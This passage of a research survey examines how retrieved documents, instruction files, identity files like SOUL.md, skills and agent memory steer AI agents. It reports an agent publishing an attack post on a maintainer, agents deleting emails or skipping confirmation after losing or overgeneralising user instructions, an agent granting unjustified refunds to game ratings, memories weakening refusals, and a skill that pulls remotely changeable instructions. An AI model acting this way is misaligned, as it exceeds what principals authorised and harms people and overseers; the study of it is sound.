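
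The same study also found the reverse in one case. For questions about notable people in various occupations, the researchers used a collection with more biographies of men than of women. Without documents, Llama had almost no lean (−0.073, where −1 means always choosing the man). With five biographies, its score was −0.664.

Zhao and colleagues describe both results with one formula:

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + b

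Here R is the lean of the answers, Eₚ is the average lean of the documents in position p, wₚ is the weight the model gives to that position, and b is mostly the model's own lean. The formula predicted the results of new document arrangements well in 17 of 24 settings. It also shows that removing curated text doesn't make an agent neutral, because answers given without documents reflect b, which comes largely from the model's training. Removing the text therefore shifts influence from the curator to the developer.

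### A fixed balance of documents as a repair

Yang and colleagues propose a fix that doesn't require knowing who added each document. A small classifier labels the top 20 search results as supporting, opposing or neutral. A simple rule then picks the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one, looking as far down as rank 50 if a category runs short. The system also adds a note warning the model that its material may be lopsided and asking it to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides.

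At the 18.9% level, the full repair brought Claude Opus 4.8's scores from +0.373 to +0.024 and from −0.325 to +0.019. Most of the correction came from the choice of documents, because a warning can make a model more cautious about the arguments it has but can't supply the missing ones. Balancing the documents without the warning note gave +0.153 and +0.038, while the note without balancing gave +0.256 and −0.291.

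With the balancing repair, about one in five documents the model read was still an added one. A standard method that picks documents for their dissimilar content let slightly fewer through in the opposing case but left a lean of −0.148, compared with +0.038 for balancing. Five documents can use different arguments and wording and still all take the same side. Balancing also seems to add little time, since labelling 20 documents took about 1.5% of the time needed to write an answer. On the original knowledge base, an automated judge rated the balanced answers higher for their coverage of arguments (4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.0) and about the same for accuracy. At the lowest level of added documents, the improvement wasn't statistically significant. The study used only one search program and English text.

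Wu and Saxena tried filtering out suspicious passages instead. Their filter reduced the lean in the three models' answers by a factor of five to nine. It also removed useful material when nobody had tampered with the collection, lowering their measure of relevant passages in the top five from 0.64 to 0.56. When five or ten one-sided passages had been added, those passages still made up about a fifth of the top five after filtering. Balancing seems better for controversial questions because it doesn't require guessing which documents are hostile.

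For the purchasing agent, though, a fixed balance could do harm, because delivery records are matters of fact and equal space for good and bad reports can misrepresent them. With two good reports and two bad ones for each supplier, A and B would both look late half the time, giving expected costs of 125 for A and 135 for B. The agent would correctly choose A, but it would make the same choice if A were actually late 80% of the time.

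A representative sample would suit such records better. Agrawal and colleagues try to do something similar with opinions by retrieving a set whose mix of views matches that of the whole collection. Their method narrowed the gap between the two mixes by 18% to 48% on seller forums and hotel reviews. On the forums, however, the results covered fewer categories of seller by revenue (68.1%, down from 78.3%). A sample can therefore become more representative in one respect and less so in another, and whoever decides which respects matter is also curating what the agent sees.

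Representative sampling also copies any imbalance the collection already has. If the wiki's editors never uploaded records of A's punctual deliveries, a representative sample of the wiki will be unfair to A. An auditor can measure balance only among the documents in the collection. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* makes the related point that corrections that redirect the reader's attention can restore the right decision without restoring the information that the selectors withheld.

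### Agents that search for themselves

In the experiments above, a program chose which documents the model read. An agent with a search tool writes its own queries and decides which results to open, so it might find the other side without help. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten models in small invented worlds, each with a question, a known answer and 19 to 29 short documents.

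In one test, the first page of search results contained a document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and a neutral one, and the researchers changed only the order of the results. Agents were more likely to adopt the wrong answer when the document supporting it came before the one supporting the right answer, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in the nine models with a clear effect. When the researchers instead put all the evidence into the prompt in full, the order of the documents made no detectable difference for nine of the ten models. Having to search apparently made the agents more sensitive to the order of the results.

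One of the documents in this test was false, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of steering with true documents. But both versions used the same collection, so a curator who controlled only the ranking would have had this effect. Agents were also allowed only three tool calls, counting both searches and opening documents. Several models often declined to choose an answer.

Xiao and Yu recorded each stage of the search, which helps show where each model failed. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials where it opened the right document and in 43% of the trials where it didn't open it, so its errors depended on which documents it read. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer in 66% of trials even after opening the right document, so making that document easier to find would not have been enough.

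In another test, the user added a mistaken guess and asked the agent to check it. The accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna fell by 43.5 points, and its searches became 55.5 points less likely to return any evidence against the guess. It tended to repeat the guessed name in its queries, so the keyword search returned documents containing that name, and the agent in effect chose which documents it saw. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy. A passing suggestion in a knowledge base might lead to the same kind of search, though the experiment tested only guesses from the user.

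Telling agents to look for contrary evidence had mixed results. With that instruction, GLM-5 became 30.1 points more accurate, though it opened hardly any more contrary documents. MiniMax M2.5 opened them 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. An operator who adds "read both sides" to the system prompt should therefore check whether the agent's decisions improve, not just whether it complies.

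### Shifted answers and shifted goals

Most of these experiments don't seem to show a change in the agent's goals. An agent that gives a more favourable answer about a disputed policy after reading favourable documents has different evidence, but its aim may be the same. Yang and colleagues told the models to answer from the documents, Zhao and colleagues told them to choose based on the context, and the models largely did so. None of these studies ran the earlier test for telling a false belief from a new priority.

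The objection is less convincing where the stated goal leaves a question of value open. Suppose the buyer had asked for a "responsible" supplier, and the knowledge base contained mostly arguments for paying more to support local firms. Those arguments concern what the company should value. An agent that accepted them would be giving weight to something new, and better delivery figures wouldn't reverse that. The questions in these studies are closer to this case than to the one about delivery records. But the studies measured the stance of written answers, and we can't infer from a shift of 0.33 on that scale how much more an agent would pay.

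Experiments on product choice are closer to the purchasing case. *Reading Too Much into Context (2026)* describes a task in which product specifications and a stated rule determine one correct choice. Adding reviews about features irrelevant to the rule more than doubled the probability of choosing an inferior product, and the effect appeared in all five models. The increase was larger when the inferior product failed a hard requirement (13.5 percentage points) than when it qualified but cost more (8.1 points).

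Changing which product the reviews discussed shifted the choice by 16.89 points, while replacing criticism with praise shifted it by only 2.19. A false belief doesn't explain this well, because the models already had the specifications, and criticism should have made the product less attractive. A new priority doesn't explain it well either, since an agent that had come to care about the reviewed features would presumably care whether the reviews were good. The models seem to favor a product simply because it is mentioned, much as past orders can attract repeat orders. If so, a curator could help supplier B by filling the knowledge base with material about B, including complaints. The models made these choices in a test with a known answer, not in live purchases, but they did depart from a clearly stated goal.

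Selection can also affect what an agent learns about its own user. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel (2026)* tests a shopping assistant that questions a simulated user before choosing a product. Across 40 invented cases, the assistant chose the sponsored product in 40% after a neutral question and in 70% after a question targeted to favour that product. The targeted question left users worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. Every choice stayed within the user's budget, so all of them would have passed a check of the explicit constraints. A milder version, which mentioned the platform's incentive but nearly always asked about both relevant features, changed no choices.

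This result is a better answer to the sceptic than the opinion studies are. The assistant may have kept its broad goal of pleasing the user throughout, but it had only a partial account of what the user wanted, so the product ranking it acted on could be one the user would have rejected. The cases were few and artificial, and nobody has shown that the effect would be as large with real shoppers.

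Sellers have an interest in such effects, and some companies have gone further by planting recommendations in assistants' memories. *A Cue's Hidden Price (2026)* describes an earlier experiment, ABxLab, in which changing prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive messages shifted shopping agents' choices in large and predictable ways. It also proposes a common scale for comparing these influences, which measures each cue by the change in a product's price that would exactly offset it.

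## Instruction files, skills and identity documents

Reviews and delivery records influence an agent through what it infers from them. Instruction files, skills and identity documents address the agent directly, and the software reloads many of them every session. A single sentence in one of them can therefore affect thousands of decisions, including some its author never thought about.

Some of this text describes how to work, such as "get three quotes before ordering" for the purchasing agent. Other text describes what to value or who the agent is, such as "you are a tough negotiator who never overpays". The instruction about quotes covers a situation its author foresaw, but if a supplier disputes an invoice, for example, the agent has to decide what a tough negotiator would do.

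OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents on one's own computer, keeps an agent's instructions and identity in separate files. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), AGENTS.md contains operating instructions and priorities, while SOUL.md contains the agent's persona, tone and boundaries. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends putting opinions, humour and a default level of bluntness in SOUL.md, and warns against using it for security policy. The contents of the two files still overlap, since the priorities in AGENTS.md express values and the boundaries in SOUL.md are rules.

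An empty identity file, like an empty knowledge base, leaves the developer with more influence. In Hermes, another agent program, the identity file SOUL.md comes first in the system prompt and replaces the built-in identity. According to Nous Research's *Use SOUL with Hermes*, the program falls back on the developer's own text if the file is empty. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind Viruses* that idle agents with no task or identity were more likely to adopt goals from other agents.

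### Working instructions and success rates

Over 60,000 open-source projects include an instruction file for agents. In February 2026, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested whether such files help (*Evaluating AGENTS.md*). They collected 138 tasks, each a bug to fix or a feature to add, from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent tried every task with no file, with the developers' file, and with a file it had generated from the project's code. The researchers also used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark whose projects have no instruction files, so there they compared only generated files with no file. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3 30B Coder. An attempt succeeded if the finished code passed a set of tests.

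Success rates hardly changed. Generated files lowered them by an average of 0.5% on the standard benchmark and 2% on the new tasks, while the developers' files raised them by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant (p = 0.21 for the developers' files). The developers' files did better than the generated ones (p = 0.038), but that difference would not be significant after a strict correction for the researchers' four comparisons. The effect on cost was clearer. Generated files raised costs by 20% on the standard benchmark and 23% on the new tasks, and the developers' files raised them by about 19%.

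The agents did respond to the instruction files. With a file in the context, they ran more tests, searched and read more of the code, and used the project's own tools more often. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of that gap is probably because projects that mention uv are the ones that rely on it, but adding a file to the same tasks also increased the use of such tools. Many files contained overviews of the code, but these didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner. GPT-5.1 mini spent extra steps looking for instruction files that were already in its context.

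*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) reports a smaller experiment with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. Each agent tried tasks from three Python projects, attempting each task three times under each condition. The table shows the share of attempts that passed.

| What the agent received | Claude Code, 15 tasks | Codex, 17 tasks |
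|---|---|---|
| No project file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The full AGENTS.md in every session | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Project documents to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The experiment found no gain in success, but it was too small to rule out a useful one. If a file raised the success rate by 10 points, an agent would solve fewer than two extra tasks out of 17, which ordinary variation could easily hide. Khatri's simulations suggest that an experiment would need 120 to 200 tasks to detect a 10-point effect 80% of the time. With 17 tasks, this one had a 13% chance of detecting a 15-point effect and would have missed even a 30-point effect nearly half the time. Most tasks were also so easy or so hard for a given agent that it passed or failed them whatever it had read. Khatri calculates that the differences are probably below 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, but treats these limits as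 descriptive. The February study, with many more tasks and four models, is better evidence that any average effect is small.

One of Khatri's three projects had an AGENTS.md file with a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code launched the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with the file always in its context, and 1.67 times when it could open the same text as needed. Its working time fell by about 24%. Khatri noticed this pattern only afterwards, in a handful of tasks, and Codex's working time showed no such change. Still, one would expect this pattern if the agent had taken the warning into account.

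The two studies suggest that an instruction file can change how an agent works without changing how often it succeeds. Agents tested more in one study and ran fewer full test sets in the other, but success rates stayed about the same in both. An operator who judges a file only by success rates could conclude that it has no effect while paying a fifth more for every task.

These changes don't show that the agents had new goals, since running tests helps to fix a bug. But whoever writes the file still decides how much of the operator's money to spend on caution. To find out whether an agent has come to value testing for its own sake, a researcher could give it a change that no test could check, such as a spelling correction in a comment, and see whether it runs the tests anyway.

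### Skills that teach a method and skills that do more

Skills have a better record. *SkillsBench* (2026) compares agents with and without curated skills on 87 tasks in various fields, using 18 combinations of model and agent software. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, with gains of 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points for individual combinations.

The contrast probably arises because a skill provides a procedure for one kind of task, whereas a project-wide file mostly contains conventions and facts that an agent can find in the code. Khatri inspected attempts that had narrowly failed and found design and coding errors that no fact about the project would have prevented. In one case, the code had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again only after a failure. The field may matter too. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream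 Utility* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in software projects where skills brought limited gains, and some losses when a skill conflicted with the project's own context.

Skills can also change how carefully an agent works. *LH-Bench* (2026) removed an expert's skill file from agents that turn visual designs into working code. Codex's score for checking what it had built was 1.00 out of 5 without the file and 2.67 with it. Claude Code's overall quality improved by only 0.15 points with the file, but its costs fell by 42% because it tried fewer approaches that failed. These figures are rough because they come from only seven pairs of runs.

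A skill may contain more than a method. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes the skill that connects OpenClaw agents to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The skill directs the agent to add an entry to its list of recurring checks, so that every 30 minutes it fetches a file from Moltbook's server and follows it. Moltbook can change that file at any time, so an operator who reads the skill before installing it can't know what instructions the agent will receive later. The instructions also urge the agent to "be the friend who shows up", on the grounds that "communities need participation to thrive". An operator who installs the skill only to give an agent access to a website therefore also gives it a reason to spend time there. A supplier that offered the purchasing agent an ordering skill could do the same by including a line about the importance of long-term partnerships.

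### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) describes the change as a minor potential speed improvement, in response to a task labeled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the library, closed the proposal. According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, the task was open only to human contributors. The agent responded with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. The post, quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and of deciding that AI agents weren't welcome.

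The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their account in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had told the agent to "act as an autonomous scientific coder" by finding bugs in open-source scientific software, fixing them and proposing the fixes. The operator also told it to blog frequently about its work and its dealings on GitHub, the site where most such projects are hosted. The operator supervised the agent mostly through messages a few words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

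The operator denies requesting the post or reading it before publication, and says they replied only "you should act more professional" when the agent reported the angry reaction. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* reports that the operator apologized conditionally to Shambaugh but has not explained why the agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

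The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reprints the April version of OpenClaw's default file, which allows an approximate comparison.

| Subject | Default file | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|---|
| Who the agent is | "You're becoming someone" | "You're important", and a "scientific programming God" |
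| Disagreement | The agent may disagree and have preferences | It should have strong opinions, stop hedging and push back |
| Opposition | No specific line | "Don't stand down" if right; support free speech |
| Public actions | Be careful, and ask first when in doubt | No specific line |
| Limits | Protect privacy, behave like a guest, don't speak for the user | "Don't be an asshole", protect privacy, and "everything else is fair game" |
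| Changes to the file | The agent may make them but should tell the user | The same |

The lines missing from MJ Rathbun's file may matter as much as the ones added to it. Another version of OpenClaw's default file includes an instruction to check before taking public actions that nobody has requested. MJ Rathbun's file had no such instruction, and the operator was telling the agent to blog often and not to ask. But the file's first rule was "Don't be an asshole", which the attack on Shambaugh broke on any ordinary reading. Because the file gave the agent grounds both for and against the attack, it explains the outcome less well than it seems to in hindsight. The file contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get past a model's safety training, and Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was.

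Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post on its own. The Shamblog shows that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack came 8 hours in. The research and writing were too fast for a person working by hand, contained obvious factual errors, and had a style unlike the operator's. The agent later apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like trolling. Its comments also indicate that it received corrective guidance only after the incident.

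Shambaugh estimates a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack or approved it as it happened. The operator is anonymous, could have sent instructions at any point in those 59 hours, and has released no logs. They may have wanted attention, and they waited six days to come forward. Someone also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story began to spread, although Shambaugh suspects that unconnected opportunists were responsible.

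The remaining 5% covers the possibility of a person pretending to be an agent. No attack of this kind had happened before. One early study estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

These odds are Shambaugh's own judgement, and he was the target of the attack. The activity pattern is good evidence that an agent was running unattended, but, as he acknowledges, it doesn't rule out that someone gave the agent a single instruction to retaliate.

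Nobody knows who wrote the decisive lines either. Like the default file, this one ends with an invitation for the agent to change it ("This file is yours to evolve"). Misspellings such as "Your a scientific programming God!" suggest a human author, while many other lines read like a model's writing. The operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" and the line on free speech were added or given their current wording. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, where it could have found ideas. Shambaugh thinks it most likely that the operator supplied several lines and the agent then edited and added to them.

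Even a full editing history would not show that the file caused the attack. The operator switched between models from several companies, so the model may have mattered more than the file. The instruction to blog and the operator's habit of replying "respond how you want" may also have contributed. The case became famous because it went badly, and an agent with an equally combative file that accepted a rejection politely would not have made the news. To establish causation, researchers would have to repeat the same rejection many times on several models, with the default file and with MJ Rathbun's, then remove the suspect lines one at a time.

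### Experiments that vary the identity file

Controlled experiments in 2026 have mostly tested milder behaviour. Wilson and colleagues ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One agent was the control. Four differed from it only in SOUL.md, four only in the model, and four only in AGENTS.md. The average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words across the different SOUL.md files, 96 to 216 across the substitute models, and 66 to 93 across the AGENTS.md versions. The agent with a contrarian's SOUL.md used about 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, compared with 11 for the control.

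Wilson and colleagues conclude that personality files have the strongest effect on behaviour, but their design can't quite support that. They chose how extreme to make each version, and one SOUL.md included an instruction to speak rarely. The message that started each session also reminded these agents to follow their SOUL.md. They ran only one agent per version. The results do show that a few paragraphs can make an agent much more argumentative, though the experiment didn't measure whether it became hostile.

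A persona can also affect what users learn. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compares characters with the same model and tools but different persona descriptions. Their tone and humour varied sharply, but their facts stayed correct and their core advice stayed the same. However, some characters gave less complete answers than others, and each added suggestions that fit its persona. With a "concise" persona, the purchasing agent might correctly report the cheapest supplier but leave out that supplier's history of late deliveries, giving the buyer one-sided information.

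*Is this machine playing?* (2026) reran five Claude Code agents for 30 hours in a virtual island world without a SOUL.md identity file and with a much shorter system prompt. Their range of activities was not clearly different from that of agents given the full text. Five agents are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and agents with different priorities could still show a similar range of activities. Still, the result suggests that the model and its surroundings can account for much of what people might attribute to an identity file.

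*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) found a larger effect on tasks that involve a decision, such as handling a suspicious payment or approving a supplier's contract. The agent's original self-description called for careful reasoning, and the edited one called for decisive answers with few caveats. In a second model's scoring of the responses, the edit raised the score for favouring immediate action from 3.0 to 6.0 and lowered the score for recognising uncertainty from 7.0 to 4.0. The experiment used only five tasks and one small model, GPT-4.1 mini. It scored written answers rather than actions, so some of the change may be stylistic. But an agent that approved contracts this way would take more risks with the company's money, even though the edited self-description didn't mention contracts.

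Agents rewrite their identity files when they can, though not always for the worse. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a 48-hour test on Moltbook with four models and three starting versions of SOUL.md, ranging from trusting to security-minded. The less capable models rarely changed their files, and MiniMax-M2.1 changed its file the most. Agents that started with the security-minded version mostly left it alone, so the starting text affected how much they rewrote. The researchers then gave all four models a file that one MiniMax agent had rewritten, and their failure rates on 30 security tests fell by 3 to 20 points. This is some evidence against assuming that self-editing made MJ Rathbun aggressive, but agents on Moltbook were reading a lot about security at the time, and the tests didn't cover how agents treat people who reject their work.

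Restoring the old text may not undo the effects of an edit. In Tallam's experiment, the agent also stored memories while it was using the edited description. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memories in place. The agent's score for how strongly its answers showed the decisive style had risen from 2.0 to 7.0, and it fell only to 5.4, so 68% of the change remained.

However, the edited description may not have caused this. Users repeatedly asked for speed and confidence in the interactions that produced the memories, and an agent with the original description might also have stored those requests and acted on them. Tallam didn't test whether it would. Either way, an operator who restores an old SOUL.md and expects the old behaviour should also check what the agent has stored in the meantime.

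## Memory the agent builds up over time

A memory store mostly grows out of the agent's ordinary work, with the agent as its main curator, whereas an instruction file usually has an author who can explain it.

Memories pass through a cycle in which the agent records an event, condenses it into a note, keeps or discards the note, retrieves it when it seems relevant to a later task, and acts on it. Suppose the buyer asks the purchasing agent to order a box of cable ties. The agent asks for confirmation, and the buyer replies, "Just order it, you don't need to check with me." The agent notes that the buyer doesn't want to confirm orders. The cable ties arrive on time, so nobody has a reason to delete the note. Three months later, the agent retrieves it while renewing a year's supply of steel and signs the contract without asking. The agent has put speed before caution, though nobody at the company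 decided that it should.

The same cycle makes memory useful. A buyer who has explained once that deliveries go to the back gate shouldn't have to explain it again. The agent goes wrong when it applies a lesson outside the situation it came from, or loses one that still holds.

### Rules that summaries leave out

Agents condense their history during long sessions as well as between them. Most popular agents rely on this compaction within a session, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), and OpenAI's Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trace of 13 million sessions of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, in which the median compaction removed 72.8% of the context.

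Satish and colleagues also ran coding agents nearly 35,000 times, with three open-weight models and 65 ways of shortening the history. One of the models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, fixed 53.0% of software bugs with its full history. It did about as well (53.7%) when the software deleted only old tool outputs, but fell to 42.0% when a model summarised the whole history. Both methods used a little under 60% of the tokens that the full history used. A combination of the two methods solved 52 of 100 tasks, compared with 53 for the full history, but it solved seven that the full history didn't and missed eight that the full history solved. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since an agent can solve a borderline task on one run and fail it on the next.

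The agents in that study could lose details of their work but not their instructions, because the software always kept the system prompt and the task word for word. Instructions that a user gives in conversation often aren't protected in this way. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it received a message to continue that didn't authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

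Only 25 of the 100 summaries still contained the user's instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it was present (8%). In one session, the user had asked only for suggestions, but the model writing the summary restated the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten. The agent's stated goal had changed without any principal's approval. Repeating the instruction after compaction only partly fixed this, reducing the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

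That experiment used one open model, gpt-oss-120b. In a wider test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 such instructions into transcripts of about 100,000 tokens. The compaction methods they tried kept 17% of the instructions on average, with a range of 0% to 98%. Many of the transcripts were unrelated conversations joined together, which may make one early instruction unusually easy to lose. But no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 instructions from real software projects.

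Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found a much better rate in 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, where the next summary preserved 81% of 269 user instructions. But the summaries omitted only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, compared with 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. An agent can also recover much of what it was building from its own files, but a rule of conduct may exist only in the conversation. In the purchasing case, "order 400 brackets" would probably survive because it is in the draft order, but "don't contact the supplier before Friday" could easily be lost.

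Repeated summaries make the loss worse. In long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the models were told to include constraints. The models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73. The missing rules can't explain why agents started to cheat in these runs, because the cheating began before the first summary. But an operator who watched only task scores would have had little sign that the rules were gone, since scores barely changed with the frequency of summaries for the two models with the largest context limits whose results were informative.

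Storing rules in a separate memory helps considerably in keeping an agent close to its user's wishes. Wang and colleagues had a program extract the user's constraints, store them apart from the summary, and add them back after each compaction. This kept over 90% of the constraints in all three test settings, and the model then complied with 93% to 96% of them.

### Memories kept because they worked

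Many memory systems favour whatever led to success. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) points out that a good result is evidence that a method was useful, but doesn't give the agent permission to use it everywhere. The measure of success may also be poor. If buyers rate the purchasing agent after each order and like fast service, the agent may learn to skip the third quote.

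*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a record of past actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. Seven models took part, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A response counted as unsafe if it followed what had worked before against the interests of the user or the company. No model gave an unsafe response without the record, but with it the average unsafe rate was 71.8%. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. In one medical case, Gemini was given a record showing that reassurance had worked before, and it offered comfort and deep breathing to someone who had been shot.

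The researchers wrote these histories themselves, so the results show how readily agents follow such a pattern, not how often one develops. A simulation gives some evidence that one can develop without being written in. Shao and colleagues ran a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that, between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to win ratings. One simulation with ten test requests at a time is weak evidence about timing, but it suggests that a single rewarded mistake can affect an agent's later behaviour.

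It is harder to say whether the agent had acquired a new goal, though the company loses money on unjustified refunds either way. The agent's belief that refunds bring good ratings may well have been true. If it had come to aim at ratings, it should stop giving unjustified refunds to customers it knows can't leave a rating, whereas it should continue if it was only copying its past actions. Shao and colleagues didn't report how the agent treated such customers, so "learning to please the score" is a plausible interpretation of the refunds but not the only one.

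### Harmless experience and harmful requests

Memories can also make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software bugs and summarized its experience as written strategies. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests when it didn't have the strategies and 54.4% when it did. The share that counted as successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In roughly a quarter of cases, the agent with the strategies neither refused nor produced code that met the standard for a successful attack.

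Longer contexts can affect a model whatever they contain, so the experiment doesn't show whether the strategies themselves were responsible. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues checked this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (April 2026), using two memory systems. Agent Workflow Memory drew on a fixed store of lessons from earlier tasks, while ReasoningBank kept adding lessons as the agent worked. The seven models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and four sizes of Qwen3. All the lessons came from harmless tasks.

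With the fixed store, the agents carried out a larger share of harmful requests with every model on all three safety tests. With the growing store, the tests for five of the models included a control that replaced the memories with extra system instructions of equal length. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the agents carried out in a web browser.

| Model | No memories | With memories | Extra text of equal length |
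|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra text made little difference, which is good evidence that the content of the memories caused most of the increase. Memories also raised the rate in a test with simulated household tasks, by 3 to 9 points. Retrieving more memories at a time also made GPT-4o less safe, although each memory was harmless on its own.

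Zhao and colleagues think the cause is that such memories describe how to get things done and seldom when to stop. Their case analysis suggests there is also another cause. In 18% to 39% of the household cases where memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, the memories mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, so that it completed a task it had previously failed. Those agents had become more competent, but their priorities may not have changed.

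When the researchers added the agent's refusals of harmful tasks to its memory store, harmful behaviour rose much less, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. Shao and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, telling agents to treat memories as reference material and decide independently. The coding agent's refusal rate recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the unsafe rate in the feedback cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Both rates remained far worse than with no memory.

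### Whether newer models do the same

The models in those two studies date from 2025 or earlier. In November 2026, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) ran related tests on five newer Claude models and GPT-5.6 for *The Memory Trap*. They tested whether an ordinary exchange in one session could lead to bad decisions in another, much as happened with the cable ties, but didn't repeat the experiments with harmful requests.

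The agents first did minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. In a fresh session, it then faced a high-stakes simulated task in which checking the available information would reveal a reason to consult the user. The system prompt included an instruction to be careful with irreversible actions. The table shows how often the Claude models went ahead without asking in 100 scenarios from everyday life. The middle column is for agents that received the full transcript of the earlier session instead of their own note.

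| Model | No memory | Full transcript | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

An agent can make an error when it writes a memory or when it acts on one. Either way, it applies the memory to a situation that the original exchange didn't cover. If the memory as written covers that situation, the agent wrote it too broadly. If it doesn't, the agent applied it too broadly when acting. A transcript records exactly what the user said, so it covers the same situations as the original exchange, and every error that the transcripts caused came from how the agent acted on them.

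A model acting as judge rated 93% of 599 of the agent's notes as broader than the user's instruction. But notes it rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions nearly as often as the broadest ones (79% compared with 86%), so reading an agent's notes isn't a dependable way to audit them.

The clearest change of goal followed a different remark, "you should prioritize speed here", which the user made during a chore. Only 32 of the 575 resulting notes tied that priority to the task at hand, and the judge classed 77% to 99% of each model's notes as standing goals. With such notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped necessary checks in 51% to 72% of trials and Opus 4.7 in 13% to 28%, compared with under 1% without them. Like the finance team's note about late deliveries, these notes put more weight on one outcome, but the agent wrote them and no principal had chosen that weight.

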